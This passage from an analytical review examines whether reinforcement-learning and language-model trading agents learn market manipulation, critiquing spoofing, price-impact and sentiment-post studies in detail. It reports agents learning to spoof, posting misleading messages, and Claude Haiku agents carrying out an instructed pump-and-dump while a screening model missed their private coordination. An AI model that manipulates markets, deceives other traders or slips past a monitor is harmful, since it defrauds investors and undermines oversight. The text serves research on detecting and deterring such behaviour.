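Given these objections, the experiment shows only that a very simple learner can find a profitable pattern of bait orders within ten simulated days in a market where some traders react mechanically to visible bids and cancelling is cheap. The learner needs no concept of deception and no information about the traders it misleads. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with a different set of actions, or against traders who learn from their losses.

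*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance that Byrd co-wrote, concludes more broadly that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". It describes the agent as able to discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders". The studies it cites don't show that this happens often. One is an adversarial model by Wang and Wellman, which Byrd's 2022 paper describes as a spoofing agent that learns to disguise itself as a market maker. This is evidence that an agent that was already a spoofer learned evasion. In another, a study of liquidity, Gu and colleagues built the fake bid into the spoofer themselves.

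### Other learners facing traders who watch the book

If being able to place and cancel orders were enough for an agent to learn spoofing, spoofing should also appear in other simulations where traders react to order-book imbalance. Patrick Cheridito and Moritz Weiss of ETH Zurich have trained agents in two such simulations, though neither study was about manipulation.

*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) trained an agent to sell 20 or 60 lots (units of stock) within 150 seconds. Some of the other traders, called tactical traders, buy more often when the book is buy-heavy and sell more often when it is sell-heavy. They count orders at many price levels but give less weight to those further from the best price. An order one tick behind the best price counts for about 52% as much as one at the best price, and an order two ticks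 behind counts for about 27%. Bait placed further from the best price is therefore less likely to be filled but also influences these traders less. This trade-off doesn't arise with the OBI traders in Byrd's market, as long as the bait is within the ten levels they count.

Before training the agent, Cheridito and Weiss tested how a single large sell order waiting at the best ask affects the price. A 60-lot order pushed the price down substantially when tactical traders were present, because they responded to the lopsided book by selling, which is the reaction a spoofer needs.

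The agent learned to avoid causing this reaction. It kept many of its orders out of the book at first or placed them further from the best price. A simple strategy that offered all 60 lots at once received an average of 3.36 ticks per lot less than the initial best bid, while the agent received 0.25 ticks less. The agent could not post fake bids because it could only sell, and fake sell orders would have lowered the price it was trying to get. Byrd's agent learned from the same kind of reaction, but its different task and available actions made displaying orders profitable instead.

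The agent in the second study had much more freedom, and its setup met the basic conditions for spoofing. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained a market maker that could place up to 2 or 20 lots at a time, at three price levels on either side of the book, and cancel them later. Its reward was trading profit minus a small penalty for holding stock. It faced tactical traders and, in one version, "strategic" traders that followed a smoothed average of recent imbalance.

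Some of the results are consistent with spoofing. When tactical traders joined a market of random traders, the 20-lot agent's average profit rose from 4.66 to 5.68 ticks per lot, while the profit of a simple strategy that always quotes at the best prices fell from 3.84 to 2.88. The share of its order volume that the agent cancelled also rose as more traders reacted to the book, from 40% with random traders alone to 47% with tactical traders and 56% with both tactical and strategic traders.

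Cheridito and Weiss explain these results without manipulation. They say the order book helps the agent predict price changes, and cancelling lets it reposition its orders before a change hurts it. The agent's behaviour when it holds a lot of stock supports their explanation. A spoofer in that position would post large bids to raise the price before selling. The 2-lot agent instead put the great majority of its volume on the sell side. The 20-lot agent was more balanced but still offered to sell more than it offered to buy.

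These averages could hide occasional spoofing. Cheridito and Weiss never mention spoofing and did not check whether large orders on one side tended to come before trades on the other. A useful test would be to train the same agent against traders who react to everyone's orders except the agent's, and see whether its profit falls.

Spoofing may also have been unprofitable in this market. The agent can change its orders only every 30 seconds, so any bait has to stay in the book for that long, and other traders filled between 44% and 75% of the volume it placed. It can also place only a limited number of lots at a time, so using some as bait leaves fewer to earn the spread. Byrd's agent had none of these constraints. An agent probably needs permission to place and cancel limit orders to learn spoofing, but these results suggest that this permission is not enough.

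### No clear case of learned layering

There appears to be no published study in which an agent learned layering or quote stuffing from ordinary actions. Byrd's experiment was not designed to find layering, because the agent places all its bids at the same fixed distance from the best bid. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues model only spoofing and pinging.

The 20-lot market maker's behavior looks the most like layering. In the market with strategic traders, it spread its orders over three price levels and cancelled more than half of their volume. But it did so on both sides of the book, whereas layering is one-sided. Quote stuffing would need a different kind of simulation, in which extra messages slow other traders down. Without that effect, an agent gains nothing from flooding the exchange with messages, and it would learn not to if it were charged for each one, as in Byrd's reward.

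## When spoofing is a market maker's best strategy

Byrd's result comes from one agent in one simulated market. Cartea and colleagues instead check whether a market maker's best policy includes spoofing. If it does, any algorithm that finds that policy will spoof. The latest version of their model, in García Arenas's thesis, has stricter conditions and a narrower definition of spoofing than the 2023 version.

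### The market maker's choices

The market maker acts at regular intervals, for example once a second. It observes its inventory $q$, the number of units it holds (negative if it has sold units it doesn't own), and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It then chooses one of seven actions:

| Action | Effect on inventory | Effect on the book |
|---|---|---|
| Small buy or sell limit order at the best price | One unit, if it fills | None |
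| Large buy or sell limit order at the best price | One unit at most, if it fills | Tilts the book towards the order's side |
| Market order to buy or sell | One unit, for certain | None |
| Do nothing | None | None |

Limit orders expire before the next step, but the imbalance that a large one creates lasts longer. Other traders who see a buy-heavy book add buy orders of their own, by assumption after a short delay, so the book is still buy-heavy when the market maker next acts.

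The reward for each step is

$$\text{change in wealth} - \alpha q^2,$$

where $q$ is the inventory after the step and $\alpha$ is the market maker's inventory aversion. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. The price is equally likely to rise or fall, so holding stock brings no expected gain, only the penalty. Going from two units to three raises the penalty from $4\alpha$ to $9\alpha$ per step. The best inventory is therefore zero, and the market maker maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards.

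As $\alpha$ rises, the best action for a market maker that holds stock changes from a small buy order to a large buy order, then to a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market order to sell. The values of $\alpha$ at which the best action changes depend on the inventory and the state of the book, and some of these actions may never be best.

In the 2023 version, spoofing means placing a large limit order and then, at the next step, a limit order on the opposite side. García Arenas requires the large order to be on the opposite side from the trade the market maker needs. A market maker that holds too much stock places a large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then a sell order. If it is short of stock, it places a large sell order and then a buy order.

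### One sequence with Apple's figures

Suppose the market maker holds two units of Apple, the book is sell-heavy, and it acts once a second. These are the chances that a limit order at the best price fills within a second, from the April 2023 Nasdaq data:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Buy | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

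1. The market maker could place a small sell order, but it would have only a 10.5% chance of filling. A market order would sell a unit at once but cost half the spread, about 0.6 cents.
2. It places a large buy order at the best bid instead. There is a 22.0% chance that one unit fills, which would leave it with three units.
3. The order expires, but other traders have added bids and the book is now buy-heavy.
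4. The market maker places a sell order, which has a 19.1% chance of filling.

If the market maker is only slightly averse to holding stock, the sell order in the last step is also large. That order makes the book sell-heavy again, which is when a buy order is most likely to fill. The best policy is then to alternate between large buy and large sell orders, each of which makes the next more likely to fill.

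### The conditions

Write $p^a$ for the chance that a sell limit order fills in one step and $p^b$ for a buy limit order, with BH, N and SH for buy-heavy, neutral and sell-heavy books. The theorem starts from the pattern in the Apple table: sell orders fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and the reverse holds for buy orders. It then requires four things:

1. $p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH}$. In a buy-heavy book, sell orders fill more often than buy orders. A market maker with stock will therefore finish the sequence by selling instead of continuing to buy.
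2. $p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH}$. In a sell-heavy book, buy orders fill more often than sell orders. This gives a market maker with stock a reason to start the sequence with a buy order, provided it can tolerate a little more stock.
3. A large order makes the book more likely to tilt its way, and less likely to end up in either of the other two states, than if the market maker had not placed it.
4. $p^a_{BH}$ and $p^b_{SH}$ are close. If one kind of tilted book were much more profitable than the other, the market maker would use small orders to stay in it and would not push the book the other way.

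When all four hold, the best policy includes spoofing for some range of $\alpha$. This is guaranteed when the market maker holds stock in a sell-heavy book or is short in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, it is guaranteed either when the market maker holds stock or when it is short, depending on the fill rates.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing may still be profitable in a market that fails them. They also don't show how much spoofing earns. The first two are easy to meet, since they require only that limit orders on the thinner side of the book fill faster. Whether a market meets all the conditions therefore depends mostly on the third, which concerns how other traders respond to an order that isn't genuine.

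### Two motives

Cartea and colleagues find that a market maker places the large buy order for two reasons. It may want to return to its preferred inventory, and the large order makes its later sell order more likely to fill. Or it may want to make a quick round trip, in which the large order fills and it resells the unit while the book is still tilted.

To tell the motives apart, they compare the market maker's expected future rewards when the large order fills and when it doesn't. The market maker is better off if the order fills when $\alpha$ is low, because the half-spread is worth more than the penalty for extra stock, and better off if it doesn't fill when $\alpha$ is higher. With five-second steps, Amazon's figures support only the round trip, while Cisco's support both motives at different values of $\alpha$. García Arenas finds both motives using half-second steps.

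In the Apple example, the market maker gains from the round trip because it trades more often. If it placed small sell orders in both seconds, it would sell 0.24 units on average. By baiting first, it buys an average of 0.22 units and then sells 0.19, which raises its average number of fills from 0.24 to 0.41 and slightly increases its expected inventory.

For Cisco with half-second steps, by contrast, a sell order is about five times as likely to fill in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one (2.0% against 0.4%), and a buy-heavy book stays buy-heavy 83% of the time. After three steps, baiting once and then selling reduces expected inventory by 0.017 units, compared with 0.014 for placing small sell orders throughout. Baiting therefore helps reduce inventory only when the book stays tilted long enough to make up for the risk that the bait fills and adds stock.

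That risk depends on a debatable assumption about how quickly other traders react. The model gives the large order the same chance of filling as if the book had not yet tilted, because traders need time to react. But it also limits the fill to one unit because few people sell into a buy-heavy book, which is true only once they have reacted. If traders react slowly, a large seller could fill much more than one unit of the order, and if they react quickly, the order fills less often and the round trip becomes less attractive.

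### Inventory aversion and the spread

A market maker that spoofs risks buying more of what it already has too much of. The more tolerant it is of inventory, the less this risk matters compared with the extra trades a tilted book brings. In a real trading system, someone chooses $\alpha$ to control risk. A firm that lowers $\alpha$ to make its market maker less cautious could also make spoofing the best policy, without changing any setting related to large orders.

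A simulation in the same study supports this. Cartea and colleagues solved for the best policy of a single market maker at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and at the more tolerant $10^{-5}$, and ran each policy 10,000 times for 50 steps. The columns of the published results appear to be out of order, because some that should describe the same case disagree while others match almost exactly. If the columns are reordered so that repeated cases agree, the more tolerant market maker spoofed more often in all 18 combinations of stock and time step when it started with no inventory. For Amazon with half-second steps, it averaged 32 sequences compared with 27. When it started with four units, it spoofed more often in 14 of the 18, all except Cisco and Intel with the two shorter steps.

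A wider spread has the same effect as greater tolerance. Every expected reward in the model is a multiple of either the spread or $\alpha$. Doubling both doubles all the rewards and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the best policy depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to the spread. As the spread approaches zero, limit orders lose their price advantage over market orders. A market maker that wants to sell can then do so immediately at almost no cost, and bait would only risk adding to its stock.

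This argument holds the fill probabilities fixed while the spread changes. In a real market they would probably change too, so the result doesn't show that stocks with wider spreads have more spoofing. Tesla had the widest average spread of the six stocks, at 2.2 ticks, while Cisco's averaged one tick, but other features of Tesla's order book make tilting it less rewarding than tilting Cisco's.

García Arenas also derives a level of $\alpha$ above which an algorithm cannot learn to spoof whenever it has a position to unwind. With half-second steps, this level works out to about ten times the spread for Tesla and thousands of times the spread for Cisco. It offers little protection in practice because, by the thesis's rule of thumb, the market maker will be willing to trade only if $\alpha$ is several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread.

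### The Nasdaq test

Cartea and colleagues tested the conditions on six stocks with steps of 5, 1 and 0.5 seconds. All 18 combinations met the first two conditions. The table shows their results for a neutral book, and two measures calculated from their published probabilities for one-second steps.

| Stock | Inventory for which bait is guaranteed in a neutral book (5 s / 1 s / 0.5 s) | How often a large order must tilt the book to meet condition 3 | Extra trades from alternating large orders |
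|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Long / long / long | More than 60% | 13% |
| Amazon | Short / long / long | More than 64% | 16% |
| Cisco | Short / short / long | More than 94% | 53% |
| Intel | Long / long / long | More than 92% | 50% |
| Microsoft | Short / long / no result | More than 56% | 5% |
| Tesla | Short / short / short | More than 56% | 6% |

"Long" means holding stock and "short" means owing it. The last column compares alternating large orders with always placing a small order on whichever side is more likely to fill, for a market maker that hardly minds holding stock and whose large orders always tilt the book. The theorem's result is the same for all six stocks, but the reward for tilting the book is about ten times as large for Cisco as for Microsoft. Cisco's book is neutral more than half the time, and limit orders rarely fill when it is, so creating a tilt is worth more.

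In the published results, Microsoft with half-second steps is the only combination that fails the fourth condition. The thesis reports the same results as the 2023 paper but uses a stricter version of that condition. By the published figures, Apple with half-second steps and Microsoft with one-second steps also fail the stricter version, so the theorem covers 15 of the 18 combinations. The simulated market makers still spoofed in the other three, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

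Nasdaq records can't show whether bait would meet the third condition, because most of the orders in them are presumably genuine. The test of the fourth condition also assumes that bait never fails.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The first extension makes bait unreliable. A large buy order now produces a buy-heavy book with probability $1 - \kappa$, and a neutral or a sell-heavy book with probability $\kappa/2$ each. For most of the stocks, the third condition still holds with $\kappa$ between 0.2 and 0.5, so bait can fail fairly often. For Cisco and Intel, the condition holds only if bait works almost every time.

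This is partly because the model assumes that a failed buy order is as likely to leave the book sell-heavy as neutral, even if the book was buy-heavy to begin with. Cisco's buy-heavy book turns sell-heavy within a second only 3% of the time, so even a small failure rate makes a large buy order look counterproductive for Cisco. A more realistic model would let the book change as it normally does after a failed order. Spoofing Cisco and Intel would then probably be worthwhile with less reliable bait than the condition suggests.

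With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on how much time is left. There is no general theorem for this case, so the researchers solved it numerically by working backwards from the last of about 30 steps, with $\alpha$ at $10^{-5}$. Spoofing could occur throughout, mostly when inventory was close to zero. We can learn little from this exercise about a firm that must close its positions by the end of the day, because thirty steps cover at most two and a half minutes and the market maker does not have to sell its remaining stock at the end.

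The best policy still includes spoofing in three more variations that García Arenas solves numerically for Amazon and Cisco. In the first, the price tends to rise, so the preferred inventory is positive. In the second, two units of a large order can fill, though this is half as likely as one unit filling. In the third, the market maker can place orders at three price levels on each side.

The version with three price levels is less convincing than it looks because it assumes that a large order two ticks from the best price tilts the book as much as one at the best price, although the model measures imbalance only at the best prices. Distance matters in real spoofing. The spoofers in the Korean study placed their spoofing orders at least six ticks from the market price, and *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet,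 2025) uses both the size of new orders and their distance from the best price to predict price moves on cryptocurrency exchanges. In a better extension, bait orders further from the best price would fill less often but also have less influence.

### From the best policy to a trained algorithm

Tabular Q-learning will reach the best policy in a market with fixed probabilities if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate appropriately. Deep RL has no such general guarantee. An algorithm that doesn't reach the best policy might never find the spoofing sequence, or might spoof when it isn't profitable, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.

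The researchers used policy iteration to calculate the best policy from known probabilities, rather than training an algorithm to discover spoofing from scratch. They used Q-learning only in an experiment with two market makers, where it started from the values they had already calculated. This model is therefore weaker evidence than Byrd's agent that trial and error can find spoofing, but stronger evidence that the incentive to spoof doesn't depend on one particular design.

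The learning problem is small. If inventory can't exceed five units in either direction, there are 33 states and about 200 values to learn. But the benefit of each tilt is tiny compared with ordinary price noise. In the Apple example, the better chance of selling in a buy-heavy book is worth about 0.05 ticks, while a one-tick price move changes the value of the market maker's two units by two ticks. Averaging over about 1,600 repetitions would reduce the noise to the size of the benefit. That is feasible for an algorithm that trades every second, but it would have to learn by placing many large orders in a live market. An algorithm trained on a model of the market can avoid placing those orders while it learns, but only if the designer has built in the assumption that large orders tilt the book.

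### Traders who adapt, and regulators

Like Byrd's OBI traders, the other traders in this model keep reacting the same way no matter how often the market maker posts bait. If they learned to discount short-lived orders, the fill probabilities would move closer together and spoofing would earn less. García Arenas acknowledges this but says anyone can recheck the conditions with new data. Rechecking would show whether the usual response to imbalance had weakened, but not whether traders had learned to recognize one firm's bait.

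Spoofing may survive even after other traders adapt to it. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, some traders usually kept reading the order book when a spoofer was present. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows mathematically that spoofing can persist even when other traders take it into account, and that it raises spreads. If wider spreads also make spoofing more attractive, as in the market-maker model, the two effects could reinforce each other. But neither study supports the specific fill probabilities that the Nasdaq test relies on.

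The model also has no fines, investigations or limits on cancelled orders. Cartea and colleagues' 2020 model of a deliberate spoofer includes an expected fine, and the investor spoofs less as the fine rises and stops if it is large enough. An algorithm whose reward leaves out fines has no such reason to stop, even if its owner does. Leaving out fines is therefore realistic for a firm that trains its algorithm only on trading profit, but the model can't predict what the firm would do once it noticed the spoofing.

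### Is an order meant to fill still a spoof?

A market maker that wants its large order to fill doesn't seem to meet the definition of spoofing in US commodities law, which requires an intent to cancel. The 2023 paper called the strategy spoofing whether or not the market maker wanted the large order to fill, and concluded that the legal definition was too narrow. The later versions use "spoofing" only when the market maker would prefer the large order not to fill. The statute alone may not settle what counts as spoofing. *Spoofing in US futures markets* (Verhulst and Pennings, 2025), which analyses 204 US cases, describes the statute as broad and complex.

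García Arenas answers the objection that such a round trip is simply part of making markets by pointing out that a large order in the model never trades more than one unit. A small order would therefore earn the same immediate profit, and the larger size helps only by misleading other traders. Even when the market maker wants a fill, it wants one unit and lets the rest expire, so on this view most of the order is still meant to mislead.

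The reply is persuasive within the model but harder to apply to a real exchange, where every share in a large order can trade. A market maker might post an order for 3,000 shares because it is willing to buy them all, and cancel a second later because the price has moved. Neither the size nor the cancellation would show that the order was meant to mislead. A more useful test would be whether the algorithm still chose the large order if other traders could not see it. In the model, the algorithm would have no reason to choose it, because without the tilt a large order and a small one have the same effect.

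## Learning to move prices with trades and public messages

A trader doesn't need fake orders to move a price. It can buy real shares until the price rises, or persuade other people to buy, and then sell. Learning programs have made this pay in simulated markets where other traders follow the move, and in markets where the price responds unevenly to buying and selling. (A push can also pay through a contract held outside the market, as in the benchmark manipulation that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes.)

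### Buying ahead of trend-followers

Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable strategies. Each strategy is a list of 800 choices to buy, sell or do nothing, so there are about $10^{382}$ possible strategies, too many to try them all. The algorithm runs 10,000 candidates in the market, builds a new generation by combining and randomly altering the more profitable ones, and repeats this for 1,500 generations.

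The market has 900 other traders. They base their price forecasts partly on the recent trend, and some weight it heavily, so when the price rises, they buy and push it up further.

The most profitable strategy was to buy, wait and then sell. The program did not develop this pattern when Mizuta removed the price impact of its trades, so it depended on starting the price rise itself rather than following a trend that would have happened anyway.

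Mizuta ran the whole model only once, so it is unknown how often the search would end at the same strategy. The result also depends on the trend-followers, who keep chasing the price no matter how often they lose money doing so. Mizuta's market had a single learner, but Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that learning algorithms sharing a simulated market also find ways to manipulate prices.

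### How uneven price impact makes a round trip pay

Tsaknaki and colleagues left out the other traders altogether. In their model, a formula determines how the price responds to the agent's trades. At each of 21 steps the agent trades $v_t$ units, a positive number if it buys and a negative one if it sells:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \sigma\,\xi_t$$

$$\tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa\,v_t$$

$$f(v) = \theta\,\operatorname{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

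$S_t$ is the market price after the trade, and $\tilde S_t$ is the price the agent pays or receives. The term $\kappa v_t$ is temporary impact, which makes the current trade more expensive and then disappears. The term $f(v_t)$ is permanent impact, which shifts the price for every later trade. The random shock $\xi_t$ has a standard deviation of 1, so $\sigma$ is the market's volatility.

The exponent $\delta$ matters most. When it is 1, permanent impact is linear, so doubling a trade doubles its permanent effect on the price. When it is between 0 and 1, impact is concave, so each extra unit moves the price less than the one before. Tsaknaki and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.1, so doubling a trade raises its permanent impact by only 7%.

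A dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings and has a positive expected cash flow:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[X_T] > 0, \quad\text{where } X_T = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \tilde S_t.$$

The shocks average out to zero, so any expected profit must come from the agent's own effect on the price.

With linear impact, the expected cash flow of a round trip simplifies to $(\theta/2 - \kappa)\sum v_t^2$. Tsaknaki and colleagues use $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\kappa = 0.0003$, which would make the cash flow negative for any round trip. Buying ten units would raise the price by the same amount whether the agent bought them one at a time or all at once, and selling them would lower it by that amount.

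Concave impact breaks this symmetry. At $\delta = 0.1$, ten purchases of one unit raise the price by $10\theta$, while one sale of ten units lowers it by only $1.26\theta$. The agent can therefore raise the price with many small purchases, then sell in a few large trades that lower it much less.

### The two-speed strategy

The simplest such strategy buys $\alpha$ units a step for $n$ steps and sells everything at a constant speed over the remaining $m = T - n$ steps. Its expected cash flow is

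$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = A(n)\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B(n)\,\alpha^2,$$

$$A(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta n\,\bigl[\,n + 1 - (m - 1)\,(n/m)^{\delta}\,\bigr], \quad B(n) = \kappa\, n\, T/m.$$

The first term is the gain from selling at higher prices than the agent paid, and the second is the cost of temporary impact. As $\alpha$ grows, the cost rises faster than the gain, so small trades can be profitable where large ones lose money. For a given $n$, the best speed is

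$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)\,A(n)}{2B(n)}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}.$$

Trying every $n$ with the study's parameters gives 18 steps of buying and three of selling:

1. The agent buys about 0.18 units a step, 3.3 units in all. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000084, so after 18 steps it is up by 0.00152. Leaving aside temporary impact, the agent has paid an average of 0.00072 above the starting price.
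2. It sells about 1.10 units in each of the last three steps. Each sale lowers the price by about 0.00010, so the average selling price is 0.00142 above the start.
3. The difference, 0.00070 a unit, brings in about 0.0023. Temporary impact costs about 0.0013, most of it on the three large sales, which leaves an expected profit of 0.0010.

The agent now holds nothing, yet the price is still 0.0012 above where it started, and nothing in the model pulls it back. This permanent impact is the assumption to question. The empirical studies that Tsaknaki and colleagues cite for concave impact measure how prices react at the moment of a trade, but the arbitrage works only if that reaction is both concave and permanent. It also earns little unless the concavity is strong. With square-root impact ($\delta = 0.5$) and the other parameters unchanged, the best two-speed strategy earns only about 0.00006.

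### The learner against a model-based trader

The agent uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a deep RL method for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network outputs how much to trade, and a second estimates how good that choice is. The agent's only inputs are its inventory, the step number and the price, and it trains on 500 simulated round trips.

Its model-based rival is given the formula but not the values of $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$. It estimates them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each executed at a constant speed, and calculates the best trades from those estimates. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new round trips. The table shows the average cash at the end of a round trip. For the model-based trader, each figure averages 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, and the percentage is the share of repetitions in which the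 result differed significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Volatility | Learner, 500 round trips | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders | Two-speed strategy, true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 (p = 0.40) | −0.5942 (46%) | −0.4082 (33%) | 0.0032 (p = 0.48) |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 (p = 0.01) | −0.2562 (34%) | 0.0001 (5%) | 0.0014 (p = 0.07) |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 (p = 0.001) | −0.1071 (54%) | 0.0013 (36%) | 0.0013 (p = 0.01) |

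At medium volatility, the learner made a small but statistically significant profit. Chance alone would produce a significant result in 5% of repetitions. The model-based trader lost heavily with the same amount of data and roughly broke even with ten times as much. At low volatility, the model-based trader with 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much as the learner.

Only the volatility in the top row comes from real data. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft's price movements in April 2018, and the other two levels are less than a fifth as high. At the realistic level, no method made a detectable profit, even with the true parameters. The two-speed strategy's profit had a standard deviation of 0.144, about 140 times its expected value, so distinguishing that profit from luck would take more than 70,000 test round trips.

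The learner's rival is also weaker than it sounds. At medium volatility with 500 orders, it estimated $\delta$ at 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1. Its large losses probably come from estimates of $\kappa$ that are far too low, which make fast trading appear to cost almost nothing. Trading the maximum of 15 units in every step would cost about 1.4, so a cap on trade size would have prevented most of the losses.

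The learner's p-values are low partly because it is cautious. Its average profit was well below that of the two-speed strategy, but at medium volatility its results varied less than a third as much. Tsaknaki and colleagues show four training runs, but they report test results for repeated training of the model-based trader and not of the learner.

### A reward that favours buying

The study's conclusion is that RL can discover manipulation without being told how prices respond. The reward printed in the paper makes that harder to accept. It is

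$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2.$$

Since $v_t$ is positive for a purchase, the agent receives reward equal to the price of whatever it buys. A trader's cash flow has the opposite sign. At any price above 0.009, the largest purchase allowed maximizes this reward in a single step.

Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the direction of trading. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first. In this model, selling first and buying back later earns the same expected profit as buying first and selling later, so the direction by itself matters little.

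The last step is a bigger problem. The agent must close its position at step 21, so an agent that is merely biased toward buying will make 20 purchases and then one large sale, which is already the pattern of a profitable manipulation. By the two-speed formula, buying at any constant speed below about 0.14 units a step has a positive expected profit, whether or not the agent has learned anything about price impact. The best of these strategies buys 0.07 units a step and earns about 0.0005, which is also the learner's average profit at the two lower volatilities.

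The agent still has to discover that it should trade in small amounts. This is a real achievement for an agent that can trade up to 15 units at a time, and its trades did become smaller during training. But the printed reward doesn't explain the change. Over a complete round trip, that reward rises with the prices the agent pays and falls with the prices it receives, so it discourages the profit the agent went on to make. Perhaps the code uses a different sign convention from the paper.

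A run with linear impact would help settle whether the agent learned to exploit its price impact. No round trip is profitable under linear impact, so an agent that had learned this should stop trading, while one led by the reward's sign would keep buying. Tsaknaki and colleagues report no such run. Without it, their experiment is good evidence that the opportunity exists in the model, but weaker evidence than Mizuta's that a program discovered it.

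### Cycles with and without a crowd

Zhou and colleagues simulate a market that combines concave price impact with 20,000 retail traders who are more likely to buy after the price has risen for five days. A single institution, controlled by a small neural network, decides each day what fraction of its capacity to buy and to sell. An evolutionary search adjusts the network's 530 parameters to increase the institution's final return.

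Over 2,000 simulated trading days, the trained institution completed 8 to 11 cycles and earned an average return of 37.7%. In a typical cycle it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold gradually for 130 days, and then waited about 28 days before starting again. Fixed rules such as following the trend or betting against it roughly broke even or lost money.

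The researchers built some of the conditions for manipulation into the setup. They assumed that wash trading, or buying and selling at the same time, raises the price. They also halved the crowd's reaction to price changes while the institution is selling, so its sales set off less panic. Neither feature was essential. When the researchers switched off one at a time without retraining the network, its average return was 39.7% without the price effect of wash trading and 37.1% with the crowd's full reaction, compared with 36.7% in the standard market. An appendix also mentions a training bonus for completing cycles, but a network trained without it still completed 6 to 11 cycles.

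Zhou and colleagues then reduced the market to two equations. The cycles continued when they removed the retail traders but disappeared when they replaced square-root impact with linear impact. This agrees with the arithmetic of the two-speed strategy, where concave impact is enough to make a round trip profitable, even if no other trader follows the price.

Their claim that square-root impact is *necessary* goes further than their evidence, because they tested linear impact only in the reduced equations and did not retrain the institution in the full market. They also contradict themselves. The abstract describes a retail market with linear impact as unconditionally stable, but the analysis describes it as unstable once herding is moderately strong.

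### Posts written by a language model

A trader that can publish messages may be able to get other people to buy. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd let a deep RL trader publish messages. The simulated exchange replayed complete Nasdaq order records for nine securities on five days and placed the agent's orders in the same order book.

About every 30 seconds, the agent chooses two numbers. One sets how many shares to buy or sell. The other, from −1 to 1, sets the tone of a social media post. The software turns that number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passes it to a small Llama 3.2 language model, together with recent orders and an instruction to write as an opinionated stock analyst. The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value. The agent has no information about what either number means, and the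 language model's input doesn't include the agent's holdings.

The only reader is a second trader. About once a minute, it samples recent posts, classifies their sentiment with another language model, and trades on the assumption that the price will move in the direction of that sentiment. Most of the posts in its feed came from a language model that Byrd had prompted with historical orders.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could not post and 180 in which it could. When it could post, its average daily profit rose about 50%, from $533 to $803, and was higher for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit.

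The losses don't fit that account very well. The trader who read the posts lost an average of $17 a day without them and $20 with them, and that $3 increase is only about 1% of the agent's extra $270. The rest could have come from the recorded orders, if the reader's trades moved the price and the agent then traded with recorded buyers and sellers who could not react. The agent's extra profit could also be due to chance. Profits varied so much that the standard error of the difference would be about $200 if all the trials were independent. The trials reused the same five days, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and Byrd reports no significance test.

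These profits also come from the same hour of data the agent trained on. In an earlier test, with neither posts nor a second trader, its average profit fell from over $500 in the training hour to about $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. An agent that has trained repeatedly on one hour may have learned when prices move in that hour, which makes it harder to tell how much the posts contributed to its profit.

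Byrd infers manipulation from profit. More direct evidence would be a record of whether the agent's posts became positive when it held shares and was about to sell, but Byrd does not report this. Byrd also reports no control run with posts of random tone, which would show whether the agent's choice of tone mattered. The example posts suggest that the text depended little on any plan. One accused other traders of a pump-and-dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not taken place. Byrd returned to the subject at a conference that November in *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025).

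Language models can also do the trading themselves. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated cryptocurrency exchange where they could trade, exchange messages and launch tokens. They instructed a wealthy agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. They told the promoter to build up a position, talk up the token and sell early, and they told the small investors to trust confident messages.

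The agents chose their own wording, timing and trades, and in one run they followed the whole plan, coordinating privately, promoting the token publicly and then exiting. In half of the eight runs, another language model screened each financial request. In the run that Li and colleagues reconstruct in detail, it repeatedly blocked the token's creator from exiting but allowed a later request, and the creator's token balance changed in the same round. The screening model received only the sender's own recent messages, so it missed much of the coordination between agents. Li and colleagues state that their experiment does not test whether a model would invent the scheme without instructions.

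## How rewards, costs and fines shape what is learned

Li and colleagues told their language-model agents to run a pump-and-dump. The trading programs in the other experiments had only a reward to go on, so whether they manipulated depended largely on what the reward counted. A fairly complete reward for a trader would be

$$R = \Pi + \psi\beta - C - \phi\sum_t q_t^2 - pF.$$

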